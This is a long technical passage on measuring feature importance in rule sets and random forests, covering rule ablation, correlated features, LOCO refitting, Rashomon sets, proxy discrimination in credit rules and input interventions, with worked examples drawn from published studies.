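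Removing a feature's rules can make a useless feature look essential, because those rules may also contain conditions on useful features. Suppose 60 of 100 trees test A at the root and then test its 90 per cent copy on both branches, while the other 40 test an irrelevant feature. In the first 60 trees, the second test makes no difference to the prediction. A program may still add it because it fits a few odd training cases slightly better. All the rules from these 60 trees include the copy, so deleting the copy's rules also deletes the conditions on A, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

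The logical test for unneeded conditions solves this problem. It marks every condition on the copy as unneeded, so an analyst who drops those conditions first has no rules that use the copy left to delete. But if a tree uses the copy to correct a few cases, the condition is needed in those rules, and ablation will still remove A's contribution along with the copy's.

Correlated features can share rules more or less often than other features do. In a shallow tree, one tends to replace the other, because the second adds little once the first has split the data. In a deep tree, the program may alternate between them as it refines its predictions. An analyst can compute *u*(*F*, *G*) before deleting any rules to see which has happened.

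### Twelve features and a known formula

Strobl and colleagues generated data with twelve normally distributed features, *x*1 to *x*12, and a numerical outcome:

*y* = 5*x*1 + 5*x*2 + 2*x*3 + 0*x*4 − 5*x*5 − 5*x*6 − 2*x*7 + noise.

The last five features also have a weight of zero. The first four features have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and the rest are uncorrelated. So *x*4 is irrelevant but correlated with three relevant features. *x*1 and *x*5 have equally large effects, but only *x*1 is correlated with other features. The forests in this experiment predict a number instead of a class but choose their splits by the same greedy process.

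In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They generated 500 data sets of 2,000 cases each, grew forests of 5,000 trees with two programs, and offered one, three or eight features at each split. They also calculated how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome, ignoring the others. The outcome changes by an average of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 per unit of *x*4, although *x*4 has a weight of zero in the formula.

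The table gives these associations. I calculated the last column from the design. It shows the association that remains for each feature when *x*1 is known exactly, measured as the average change in the outcome per standard deviation of the part of the feature that *x*1 does not predict.

| Feature | Weight in the formula | Association on its own | Association once *x*1 is known |
|---|---|---|---|
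| *x*1 | 5 | 11.3 | – |
| *x*2 | 5 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| *x*3 | 2 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| *x*4 | 0 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| *x*5 | −5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| *x*7 | −2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At the root, where a tree has not yet used any feature, *x*4 is more than twice as useful as *x*5. After the tree has used *x*1, *x*5 is more useful than *x*4 and even *x*2. A real tree uses *x*1 only through a few cut-offs, so at most later splits, the usefulness of the other features will fall somewhere between the values in the last two columns.

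Strobl and colleagues found that when the program considered only one feature at a time, so that features did not compete, even the irrelevant ones reached the root of the simulated trees almost as often as the others. When it considered more features at a time, *x*3 and *x*4 reached the root less often than *x*1 and *x*2 but more often than *x*5 and *x*6, so a feature with no effect appeared there more often than two features with large effects. Nicodemus and colleagues also found that correlated features reached the root more often than uncorrelated ones when the program considered three or eight features at a time.

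The two studies differ when all splits are counted. In the first, the correlated features lost most of their advantage, but the forests still chose *x*3 and *x*4 more often than *x*7 and *x*8, their uncorrelated counterparts with equally large weights. In the second, the forests chose *x*5 and *x*6 slightly more often than the correlated features, because the correlated ones competed with each other for selection. This gap grew when the number of features available at each split rose from three to eight. Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to settings that control tree depth, which seems reasonable, since a deeper tree makes more splits after using *x*1. In both studies, *x*4 appeared more often than uncorrelated irrelevant features.

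Nicodemus and colleagues also ran the simulation with all twelve weights set to zero. The forests then split on the correlated features less often than on the others, even at the root. Correlation therefore gives a feature an advantage only when it is correlated with something relevant. Correlated noise features divide their group's share of the splits among themselves.

### Splits, scores and rules

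In the second study, the forests split on *x*5 and *x*6 slightly more often than on *x*1 and *x*2, but *x*1 and *x*2 often had higher permutation importance, the score based on shuffling. Neither ranking reflects the formula, in which all four features have effects of the same size.

Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for the high scores of correlated features. Trees tend to choose these features in early splits, and shuffling *x*1 breaks its link with *x*2, *x*3 and *x*4 as well as with the outcome, producing combinations that would hardly ever occur in real data. They proposed shuffling a feature's values only among cases that are similar in its correlated partners. This brought the scores of *x*1 and *x*2 close to those of *x*5 and *x*6 and lowered those of *x*3 and *x*4, though it still overstated *x*3 and *x*4 somewhat. Nicodemus and colleagues tried the same correction and found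 that it overstated *x*5 and *x*6 when three or eight features were available at each split. It was also so slow that they could apply it to only 500 cases from each data set.

Measures that retrain the model without a feature, such as LOCO, can understate the importance of correlated features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) compared several scores in a simulation using forests of 500 trees, averaged over 100 runs. At a correlation of 0.2, all the scores identified the important feature. At 0.8, that feature's LOCO score shrank because a correlated feature could supply much of the same information. The same correlation can raise a feature's permutation importance and lower its LOCO score, so a statement that correlation "inflates" or "deflates" importance means little unless it names the measure.

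Of these measurements, split counts are the closest to a feature's usage in the rules, but rule usage gives more weight to the root, where the forests favoured *x*4 over *x*5. I therefore expect rule usage to overstate *x*4 by more than a plain count of splits does. Extracting the rules from such forests and counting how many use each feature would test this.

Whether the prominence of *x*4 is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. A letter to the editor, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, calls it "not outright wrong" for an irrelevant feature to score highly through correlation, since importance has more than one meaning. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that such scores can be useful in genetics. Markers that lie close together on a chromosome are often correlated, so high scores for a cluster can help researchers find the region that contains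 the relevant marker. In a rule set, the presence of *x*4 correctly shows that the model uses it, but does not show that changing *x*4 would change the outcome.

### Deleting correlated features singly and together

An analyst can learn more about correlated features by deleting each one's rules separately and then deleting all of their rules together. A good comparison is between the forest in which 60 trees test A and 40 test an unrelated feature B, and an otherwise identical forest in which B is a copy that agrees with A in 90 per cent of cases.

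| Rules deleted | Accuracy if B is unrelated to A | Accuracy if B is a 90% copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those that use A | 50% | 90% |
| Those that use B | 100% | 100% |
| Both | no rules left | no rules left |

Deleting the A rules now lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of 50, because the remaining 40 trees use a good proxy. Deleting B's rules does not change accuracy in either forest. Deleting both sets and falling back on a default class lowers accuracy by 50 points, to 50 per cent. The separate deletions account for only 10 of those points, so an analyst who ran only the separate deletions would badly underestimate how much the model depends on the information that A and B share.

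The two forests have identical rule counts, and therefore identical usage and *D*. No count of the rules can show whether B is noise or a nearly perfect substitute for A. Finding out requires cases to run the rules on, or at least data on how the two features are related.

Deleting a proxy's rules can even improve the model. Suppose 45 trees test A, which always equals the label, and 55 test the imperfect copy. The majority vote follows the copy whenever the two disagree, so the full forest is right in only 90 per cent of cases. Deleting A's rules leaves accuracy unchanged, whereas deleting the copy's rules raises it to 100 per cent. Deleting only A's rules therefore makes A look useless, and its value shows only when the copy's rules are deleted.

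Comparing separate and joint deletions helps the analyst see how two correlated features are related. If deleting either feature's rules alone doesn't matter but deleting both sets does, the features are probably substitutes. If deleting one feature's rules matters and deleting the other's does not, the first may carry information that the second lacks, as A does here, or it may hold more of the votes. If even the joint deletion leaves the predictions intact, neither feature is necessary for those cases. Four correlated features allow 15 possible deletions, counting single features, pairs, triples and the whole group, and a computer can easily run them all.

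*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* similarly notes that importance scores can be low when a model could reach the same prediction from different combinations of features. The statistician Bradley Efron illustrated this with gene data on prostate cancer. Researchers have therefore developed tests for the joint contribution of a set of features. These tests measure changes in prediction error, so an analyst could use the idea of testing features together in rule ablation, but could not carry over the tests' results.

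Deleting a group of features also removes more rules than deleting one of its members, so the analyst should compare a correlated pair with other pairs before deciding that its joint effect is large. The forest with A and B has no other pair, and deleting both features would remove all its rules whether B was a copy of A or noise. The resulting 50-point loss measures the two features' joint contribution but doesn't show that they are substitutes.

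### Choosing the groups

The analyst still has to decide which features to group. *Identification of long non-coding transcripts with feature selection*, a comparative study in genetics, groups features only if every pair in the group has an absolute correlation above 0.8, and replaces each group with a single member. Strobl and colleagues adjust each feature's score for every other feature that has a correlation of at least 0.2 with it. The two procedures have different aims, but grouping features for ablation at a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.8 could give very different results for the same rule set.

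A correlation threshold does not divide features neatly into groups, because the data don't determine how to apply it. Suppose savings have a correlation of 0.85 with both income and house value, while income and house value have a correlation of 0.6. If every pair in a group must exceed 0.8, savings can be grouped with income or house value but not both. If each feature needs a correlation above 0.8 with only one other member, all three form a group.

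Strobl and colleagues found that the ranking of features in their peptide data could depend on how one handles correlation. The task was to predict whether a sequence binds, using 310 sequences with 104 features each. Ordinary permutation importance ranked "h2y8" eighth, "flex8" ninth and "pol3" eleventh. When they shuffled each feature only among cases with similar values for the features correlated with it, "pol3" rose to seventh, ahead of the other two. Both "h2y8" and "flex8" are correlated with influential features, while "pol3" is correlated only with uninfluential ones. These are small changes in importance scores, but they affect which features a researcher would study next.

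Subject knowledge can also suggest groups, as when Andrienko and colleagues hid the vessel forest's four speed features together. Grouping is easy to justify when several features measure the same thing, but harder for the time feature in the Covid-19 forest, because incidence, mobility and the season all changed over time. Hiding time together with everything that changed over time would leave almost no rules. Analysts should therefore say how they formed a group, and preferably try a narrower and a wider one.

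Pairwise correlations can also miss substitution that involves more than two features. In the formula with two relevant features and one noise feature, the noise feature is a better substitute for their sum than for either one alone. More complicated combinations of features can reproduce another feature even when none of them is strongly correlated with it individually. To look for such combinations, an analyst could train a model to predict the feature from all the others and see which ones it uses.

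### Credit rules that omit race

A lender's rules may discriminate by race without mentioning it. There are then no race rules to delete, so comparing the model before and after deletion shows no difference. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, show that removing all discriminatory attributes is not enough to rule out discrimination when somebody can combine the remaining rules with background knowledge. They tested their approach on the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan records.

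Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, explain the reasoning with an invented example. In New York City as a whole, 25 per cent of people receive the "bad" credit class. A rule learned from records without race assigns that class to people in one neighbourhood, and 95 per cent of the residents there receive it. Census data show that 80 per cent of the neighbourhood's residents are black. The rule mentions only a place, but one can work out a minimum for how it affects black residents:

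1. Of every 100 residents, 95 are in the bad class and 5 are not.
2. Of the same 100 residents, 80 are black.
3. Even if all 5 people outside the bad class are black, the other 75 black residents are in it.
4. So at least 75 out of 80, or about 94 per cent, of the black residents are in the bad class.

That is at least 3.7 times the rate for the city. Refusing credit to a neighbourhood, and thereby to the group that mostly lives there, is known as redlining. A lender can do this unintentionally, but could also choose such a rule to hide the role of race.

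In general, if a share *c* of the residents is in the bad class and a share *s* belongs to the group, then at least 1 − (1 − *c*)/*s* of the group's members are in the bad class. This minimum is informative only when *c* and *s* are fairly high. With *c* at 60 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, the minimum is 20 per cent, which is below the city's average and too low to be informative.

Even the original example does not show that the lender treats black residents of the neighbourhood differently from other residents, because at least 15 of the 20 others are also in the bad class. The burden appears in a comparison with the rest of the city. Ruggieri and colleagues let the analyst set the ratio at which a burden counts as unlawful, and their method then searches for rules that exceed that ratio.

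To use rule ablation here, an auditor would have to include the neighbourhood in the group of features to delete. The auditor would need the census data to decide this, because neither the rules nor the lender's records contain race, and would also have to judge what else the neighbourhood represents. If it also reflects flood risk or house prices, deleting its rules removes that information too, and any change in the lender's decisions could come from losing that information or from losing the information about race.

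## What refitting shows about replaceable features

A lender that deletes the income rules from its model learns how well the remaining rules perform, but not how well it could decide without knowing income. A model fitted without income might have better rules based on savings and age. To find out, the lender has to refit the model without income and compare its errors with those of the present model.

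The rules left after an ablation form a model that does not use the feature. A perfect refit finds the best such model, so it cannot do worse than those rules. The accuracy lost in an ablation is therefore an upper limit on how much accuracy the feature adds on the task, but it can be far above the true amount. The table compares the accuracy lost in ablation with the accuracy lost after refitting for three models described earlier, with all combinations of values equally common.

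| Model and feature removed | Accuracy lost by deleting rules | Accuracy lost by a perfect refit |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's six rules with default "refuse"; income | 25 points | 25 points |
| Forest with 30 trees on A, 30 on an exact copy and 40 on an irrelevant feature; A | 50 points | 0 |
| The 16 tree rules for V1, V2 and V3, with a default class; V3 | 44 points | 0 |

In the lender's case, savings and age support opposite decisions for half of the applicants, and only income can determine the right one. In the other two cases, deleting the feature's rules greatly harms the model's performance even though the task can be done without the feature.

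### Training with and without the feature

The standard refitting procedure is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where "covariate" is another word for a feature. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half with all the features.
3. Delete the feature *F* from the first half and train again with the same program.
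4. For each case in the second half, subtract the original model's error from the refitted model's error.
5. Take the mean or median of these differences and test whether it is above zero.

If the original model predicts *f*(*x*) for a case with outcome *y*, and the refitted model predicts *f*₋F(*x*), the difference for that case is

Δ = |*y* − *f*₋F(*x*)| − |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.

For a model that predicts classes, Δ is 1 if only the refitted model is wrong, −1 if only the original is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The mean of Δ is the accuracy lost by refitting without *F*.

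One of the paper's simulations shows why refitting can be more informative than checking which features a model uses. The simulation had 200 cases and 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a method that fits a linear model with few features, selected those five and twelve others. Refitting without each of these 17 features in turn separated the two groups, with intervals for the median loss well above zero for the five relevant features and around zero for the other twelve. This was an easy case, though, because the features were uncorrelated.

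The differences can also show where in its range a feature matters, which a single average would obscure. In a second simulation, one feature affected the outcome only at negative values and another only at positive values. For both, the intervals rose above zero at the values where the feature had an effect.

Refitting takes more computation than deleting rules or shuffling values, because both of those use a model that has already been trained. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a program for measuring feature importance, makes this point about shuffling. With twelve features, one round of refitting takes 13 trainings, and repeating it over 50 random splits takes 650.

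The analyst needs to repeat the refit because the result depends on how the data are split and on any randomness in training. Suppose the original and refitted models differ in correctness on a tenth of 468 test cases, the number of labelled cases in the Covid-19 study. The measured loss then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the analyst cannot reliably tell a loss of less than three points from no loss. Kathirgamanathan's comparison of Covid-19 forests with and without a time feature, in effect a refit of this kind, also left it unclear whether there was a loss, although most of the rules in a related forest used time.

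The refitted model may also have little in common with the original. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that when a program selects its own features, leaving one out can change many of the others it selects. For this reason, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result "algorithm reliance". Algorithm reliance compares two models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature.

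### Strong and weak relevance

John, Kohavi and Pfleger distinguished two kinds of relevance in 1994. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it from the full set of features loses information about the class. In symbols, for some case that can occur,

*P*(class | all features) ≠ *P*(class | all features except *F*).

A feature is weakly relevant if it adds information to some smaller set of the other features but is not strongly relevant. A feature that is neither is irrelevant.

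If features A and B are identical and both predict the class, neither is strongly relevant, because the other supplies the same information. Both are weakly relevant, because each is informative when the other is absent. The model needs only one of them, so once A is removed, B becomes strongly relevant. An analyst who classifies all the features once and then discards every one that is not strongly relevant will lose both.

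LOCO scores follow the same distinction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves, for the best possible models under two common measures of error, that a nonzero score means the feature adds information beyond all the others, so a redundant feature scores zero. One of these measures, cross-entropy, scores predicted probabilities, and under it every feature that adds such information has a nonzero score. Accuracy is less sensitive. If income raises an applicant's chance of repaying from 70 to 90 per cent, the best prediction is "will repay" in both cases, so refitting without income may leave accuracy unchanged even though income is strongly relevant.

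A feature can score zero on LOCO because it is redundant or because it is irrelevant. The opposite refit, which *xplainfi* calls leave-one-covariate-in, can help distinguish the two cases. It compares a model trained on one feature alone with a model that has no features. Two copies of an informative feature each score highly on this measure and zero on LOCO, while a noise feature scores zero on both.

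We can calculate both scores from the formula that Strobl and colleagues used to generate data for their forests. Only *x*1 to *x*4 are correlated in these data. The figures below are changes in mean squared error for the best possible models. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that both refitting scores approach such values if the fitted models approach the best possible ones.

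| Feature | Weight in the formula | Error removed by using it alone | Error added by refitting without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*1 | 5 | 127.7 | 3.3 |
| *x*3 | 2 | 121.0 | 0.5 |
| *x*4 | 0 | 116.6 | 0 |
| *x*5 | −5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| *x*7 | −2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

LOCO gives *x*4 a score of zero, whereas the simulated forests often split on it near the root. But LOCO also ranks *x*7 above *x*1, even though *x*1 has two and a half times the weight of *x*7. This happens because the features correlated with *x*1 can replace most of what it contributes.

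As with deletions, the remedy is to remove correlated features together. The losses from refitting without each of *x*1 to *x*4 separately add up to about 7, but the loss from refitting without all four is 135. This is called leave-one-group-out in *xplainfi*.

Even a group refit doesn't identify the replacements. Bach (2023) searches for them directly in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection*. The user chooses how many alternative feature sets to find and how different they must be, and a program looks for the best sets that meet those requirements. With sets of equal size, a threshold of 0.5 means at least half of the features must differ. In experiments on 30 data sets, some alternatives predicted well, though quality tended to fall as more sets or greater differences were required. Bach warns that scientists can be misled if they know only one predictive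 set and treat it as the explanation.

### Removing a rule and retraining the weights

An intermediate procedure deletes some rules and retrains only the voting weights of the rest, leaving those rules unchanged. Seror (2026) uses it in *A Random Rule Model* to study how people choose between two lotteries. He removes single rules instead of all the rules that use a feature, but the problem of replacement is the same.

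His model has twelve fixed rules. For example, one picks the lottery whose worst outcome is better, and another picks the lottery with the higher midpoint between its best and worst outcomes. Two further rules represent inattention by always picking the left or always the right lottery. For each pair of lotteries, a trained formula gives every rule a weight that depends on features of the pair, such as the difference in expected value. The predicted share of people who choose left is the weighted share of the applicable rules that recommend left.

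Seror trained the model on 9,831 pairs of lotteries, using 50 random splits with 90 per cent of the pairs for training. He then removed each of the ten rules other than the inattention rules, retrained the weights, and measured the change in mean squared error on the remaining 10 per cent of pairs. The full model's error was 0.0117.

| Rule removed | Average weight in the full model | Change in error |
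|---|---|---|
| Most salient comparison | 9.3% | +4.7% |
| Regret | 7.2% | +1.2% |
| Second most salient comparison | 3.9% | +5.3% |
| Higher midpoint | 0.7% | −0.3% |

The salience rules pair the best and worst outcomes of one lottery with those of the other. The first rule follows the pair of outcomes with the greatest contrast, and the second follows the pair with the next greatest. The second rule has less than half the average weight of the first and applies to only 41 per cent of the lottery pairs, yet removing it did slightly more damage than removing the first. Seror suggests that it contributes something the other rules do not replicate. The two effects are too close to rank with confidence, but both are more than twice as large as any other.

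Removing the midpoint rule slightly improved the fit, which Seror attributes to the loss of a nearly redundant rule. The interval for the change runs from −0.00009 to 0.00001, so there may be no improvement. The rule is still plausibly redundant, because if one lottery's worst and best outcomes are both better than the other's, its midpoint is also higher. The midpoint rule can therefore add something only when the rules for those two outcomes disagree or do not apply.

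The results also show how unstable refitting can be. Seror ranked the rules separately in each of the 50 splits and calculated the rank correlation between every two splits, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.93 for rankings by weight but only 0.44 for rankings by the effect of removal. For one pair of splits, the correlation between removal rankings was −0.64, so an analyst with a single split could have reported a very different order.

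Removing many rules together had a much larger effect than the separate removals suggest. In another test, Seror kept only the three rules with the greatest weight, which in every split were the first salience rule and the two inattention rules. Error rose by about 0.0079. The separate effects of the nine removed rules add up to only about 0.0014, so when one of them was removed alone, the others must have compensated for it.

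Seror also looks at how the weights change when a rule is removed. He divides 1 by the sum of the squares of the average weights to get an "effective number of rules", which is 5.8 for the full model. Removing any rule other than regret lowered this number, which he takes as a sign that most of the rules are substitutes. But deleting a rule and rescaling the other weights without retraining already lowers the number whenever the deleted rule has a weight below about 29 per cent, and all ten do. Comparing the retrained weights with the rescaled ones would test substitution better.

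Retraining the weights after a rule ablation would also be useful, and it takes less compute than growing new trees. In the forest with 30 trees on A and 30 on its copy, retraining after A's rules are deleted could shift the vote to the copy and restore full accuracy. Retraining cannot help if the original model has no rules that use the copy, as when a single tree splits on A and stops. In that case, only a full refit would show that the copy can replace A.

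### Listing the good rule sets

A refit produces one alternative model, but many others may be just as good. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, find such sets for models made of rules. All their rules predict "yes", and any case that no rule covers gets "no". The score of a rule set *S* is

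score(*S*) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for each rule. The Rashomon set contains every rule set whose score is at most a chosen threshold θ.

Thirty candidate rules can form about a billion rule sets, so the program has to skip most of them. Adding a rule can never correct a false "yes", so a set's share of false "yes" predictions plus its penalties so far is a minimum score for every larger set that extends it. Suppose the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.1, the score limit, θ, is 0.5, and a set of three rules wrongly predicts "yes" for 15 per cent of cases. The minimum is then 0.45, and another rule would raise it to at least 0.55, so the program can ignore all extensions of that set. On credit data with 30 candidate rules, this search found all 2,807 qualifying rule sets in 0.07 seconds, while a search without such shortcuts took more than eight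 hours.

When there are too many qualifying rule sets to list, Ciaperoni and colleagues sample them. The program draws some candidate rules at random and keeps only the rule sets that contain an even number of them, or only those that contain an odd number. Each such condition removes about half of the sets. After enough conditions, the program can list the few sets that remain and pick from them at random. It can also estimate the total by doubling the number of remaining sets once for each condition. On the credit data, the estimate was 2,810, and the true total was 2,807.

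The paper's main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. Its version of the public COMPAS data set has 6,489 records. The paper's figures show rule sets with accuracies from 0.56 to 0.65. Two rule sets of similar accuracy could differ greatly in how unequally they predicted reoffending for different racial groups.

Calling some of these models "near-optimal" is generous. The data contain 1.23 people who did not reoffend for each one who did, so predicting "no" for everybody would be right about 55 per cent of the time. A rule set that is right 56 per cent of the time is barely better. Widening the threshold makes a Rashomon set more varied partly by adding worse models.

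In a case study on the same data, Ciaperoni and colleagues measured each feature's importance in all 2,003 rule sets of a Rashomon set. They swapped the first and second halves of the feature's column, so that its values no longer matched the cases, and divided the new score by the old one. They recorded the smallest and largest ratio for each feature. They also drew samples of 400 rule sets 48 times, and the estimates were consistently close to the true values, so an analyst may not need the full list.

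The ratio of the two scores understates how much the error changes, because both scores include the penalty for the number of rules. Suppose a set has three rules with a penalty of 0.1 each, and the swap raises its error from 0.35 to 0.45. The error grows by 29 per cent, but the score rises by only 15 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.75.

They also counted the share of rule sets that use each feature, and argue that if two features have equal ratios, the more frequent one is more important. This count has the same weakness as counting rules in a forest, where correlated features share the splits. Two interchangeable features may each appear in only half of the good rule sets, even though every good set needs one or the other. The frequency also depends on which candidate rules the program starts with.

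### The range of a feature's importance

The smallest and largest ratios come from an idea of Fisher and colleagues. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

reliance = error after scrambling the feature ÷ error before scrambling.

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the error, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range of reliance over all well-performing models of a chosen kind.

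Suppose yes and no are equally common, and A and an exact copy of it each match the label in 90 per cent of cases. The model "follow A" has an error of 10 per cent. Scrambling A raises the error fivefold, to 50 per cent, and scrambling the copy leaves it unchanged, so the model's reliance is 5 on A and 1 on the copy. These values are reversed for "follow the copy", so the range for each feature extends from 1 to at least 5. The low end shows, as a refit would, that a good model can do without the feature, and the high end shows that another good model depends on it heavily.

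According to Fisher and colleagues, if the largest value in the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and an analyst can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the smallest value is high, every good model relies on it heavily. A wide range that starts near 1 is typical of a replaceable feature, but a strongly relevant feature can also have one if it contributes less accuracy than the analyst is willing to lose.

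Estimated ranges may be too wide, because the model with the highest measured reliance may have overfitted the sample or may be the one whose reliance the sample overstates most. Fisher and colleagues derive limits on such errors, but say the resulting intervals are too wide to be practical, and use repeated resampling of the data in their applications.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks each feature by how much worse a collection of near-optimal trees performs without it. On the "bank" data, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, compared with 0.64 for the best 100 trees. On the "diabetes" data, the best tree alone reached 0.71. A single tree may therefore not be enough to rank features reliably, though a hundred may be in many cases.

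The range of importances also depends on which kinds of model the analyst includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set containing several kinds of model with one containing only sparse decision trees. For one task, the importances agreed across the models in the mixed set, but certain features had negative importance for some trees in the tree-only set, meaning that scrambling those features improved the trees' performance. A neural network could apparently solve that task perfectly, but the tree-only set excluded neural networks.

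The choice of search program may matter less. In *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), the importances of the top 20 features from a faster program had a correlation close to 1 with those from an older one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to unmeasured relevant variables, a difficulty the epidemiologist raised about travel between Spanish provinces.

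### The model in use

An applicant refused a loan may object that the lender used only one model, so the fact that other good models would have ignored income does not explain the refusal. A range from 1 to 5 is compatible with a model that depends entirely on income and with one that never uses it.

The objection is correct about what the lender's model does. An analyst who wants to know that should test the model itself, by changing the applicant's income or measuring how much the model relies on it. The range shows whether the lender needed to rely on income to predict well. If an equally accurate model relies on income much less, the lender could have used that model instead. The range also indicates how far the model's reliance on income might shift the next time the lender retrains it on new data.

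An analyst can report both a feature's role in one model and how that role varies across alternative models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for the 1,000 best sparse logistic models fitted to artificial data with highly correlated features. Each model turns a weighted sum of a few features into a probability. For each feature, the paper removes that feature's contribution from every model, keeps the other weights fixed, and records how much the error grows. A chart shows the range of these increases across all the models and marks the value for the best one. Because the other weights stay fixed, each value describes an existing model, as a rule ablation does.

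The objection is harder to answer when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They looked at models that predict the COMPAS score fairly well and measured how much those models could rely on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. That conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check without access to COMPAS.

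## What intervention shows about causal influence

Rule ablation does not show whether a lender would have granted a refused loan if the application form had listed a higher income, which is a causal question about the model. It also does not show whether a higher income would have made the applicant more likely to repay, since that depends on cause and effect in the world.

To find a feature's effect on the prediction, the analyst keeps the model *f* fixed and changes one input of a case *x*:

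*f*(*x* with *F* = *a*) compared with *f*(*x* with *F* = *b*).

To find its effect on the outcome *Y*, somebody has to change the feature in the world, or work out what would happen if they did:

*P*(*Y* | do(*F* = *a*)) compared with *P*(*Y* | do(*F* = *b*)).

The "do" marks a value that somebody sets rather than observes. A rule ablation runs the same case through two models, one with *F*'s rules and one without, and changes neither the case nor the world.

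### Three rules with three answers

Suppose a lender has these rules, with "refuse" as the default class:

- if income is high and savings are high, grant;
- if income is low and savings are high, grant;
- if savings are low, refuse.

Half of the applicants have a steady job, which the lender does not record. Savings are high for 90 per cent of the people with a steady job and for 10 per cent of the others. Income is high for half of each group and is unrelated to savings. Repayment depends only on the job and on income:

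| Chance of repaying | Income high | Income low |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 90% | 80% |
| No steady job | 30% | 20% |

Savings don't affect repayment here, but they are a good proxy for a steady job. Among applicants with high savings, 84 per cent of those with high income repay, and 74 per cent of those with low income. Among applicants with low savings, the figures are 36 and 26 per cent. At either income level, most applicants with high savings repay and most with low savings do not, so no model that uses only these two features can classify applicants more accurately than the three rules do.

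| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when the lender deletes the feature's rules | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions that change when the feature switches between high and low | 0% | 100% |
| Rise in the chance of repaying when somebody raises the feature | 10 points | 0 |

Deleting the rules for either income or savings produces a lender that refuses everybody, so the two ablations have identical results. Yet the original lender's decision always depends on savings and never on income. In the real world, however, a higher income helps people repay, while higher savings do not.

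Applying the logical test for unneeded conditions would merge the first two rules into "if savings are high, grant". Income would then appear in no rule, so the ablation and the input test would give the same result for income. Their results would still differ for savings, because the default class happens to give applicants with low savings the same answer as the deleted rule.

### Changing an input

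An analyst can measure a feature's effect on predictions as follows:

1. Take real cases and record the full model's prediction for each, including any vote or default class.
2. Replace the value of *F* in every case and leave the other values alone.
3. Run the same model again.
4. Report how many predictions changed, and for which cases.

A yes-or-no feature can only be switched to one other value, but the analyst has to choose a replacement value for a feature such as age. If the rules only test whether an applicant is over 30, changing the age from 31 to 30 can reverse a decision, while changing it from 60 to 31 cannot.

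One solution is to draw replacements at random. In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick replaces a feature's value with values drawn from the data and averages over many cases and draws. ("Ablation" here means randomizing an input, not deleting rules.) Because a random draw can return the value the case already had, randomly replacing savings would change only half of the lender's decisions.

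Merrick measures the change in loss rather than the number of predictions that change, and the loss can stay the same even when every prediction changes. If a model follows a feature unrelated to the outcome, switching that feature changes every prediction. But if both classes are equally common, the model is right half the time both before and after the switch. An auditor who suspects that a model uses an irrelevant feature should therefore count changed predictions, since the loss may not change.

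Merrick also gives confidence intervals, and one version treats each combination of a case and a draw as a separate observation. Using a hundred draws per case instead of one would then make the interval ten times narrower. That seems too narrow, because repeated draws add no new cases. An analyst who wants to generalise to new applicants should average the draws for each applicant and compute the interval from those averages.

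Changing one input at a time can also miss features that matter together. The earlier policy requires two favourable facts out of three. An applicant with high income, high savings and an age over 30 still gets the loan if the analyst changes any one of these facts, so each feature looks irrelevant on its own. Changing any two leads to a refusal.

### Breaking a rule

A related test starts from a rule instead of a feature. An online catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a version by Pornprasit and colleagues (2021) for rules that explain another model. The analyst takes a case that satisfies the rule, changes it to violate the rule's conditions, and runs the model being explained on the changed case. If the rule captures part of how the model makes predictions, the model's prediction should tend to change. The analyst can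 count how often the predicted class changes or measure how far the predicted probability moves.

Most rules can be broken in several ways, and the result may depend on which one the analyst picks. For example, suppose an applicant satisfies "if income is high and savings are high, grant" in the three-rule model. Lowering only the income does not change the decision to grant the loan, because the second rule applies. Lowering the savings leads to a refusal, whether or not the income is also lowered. An analyst who always broke both conditions at once would not discover that income is irrelevant.

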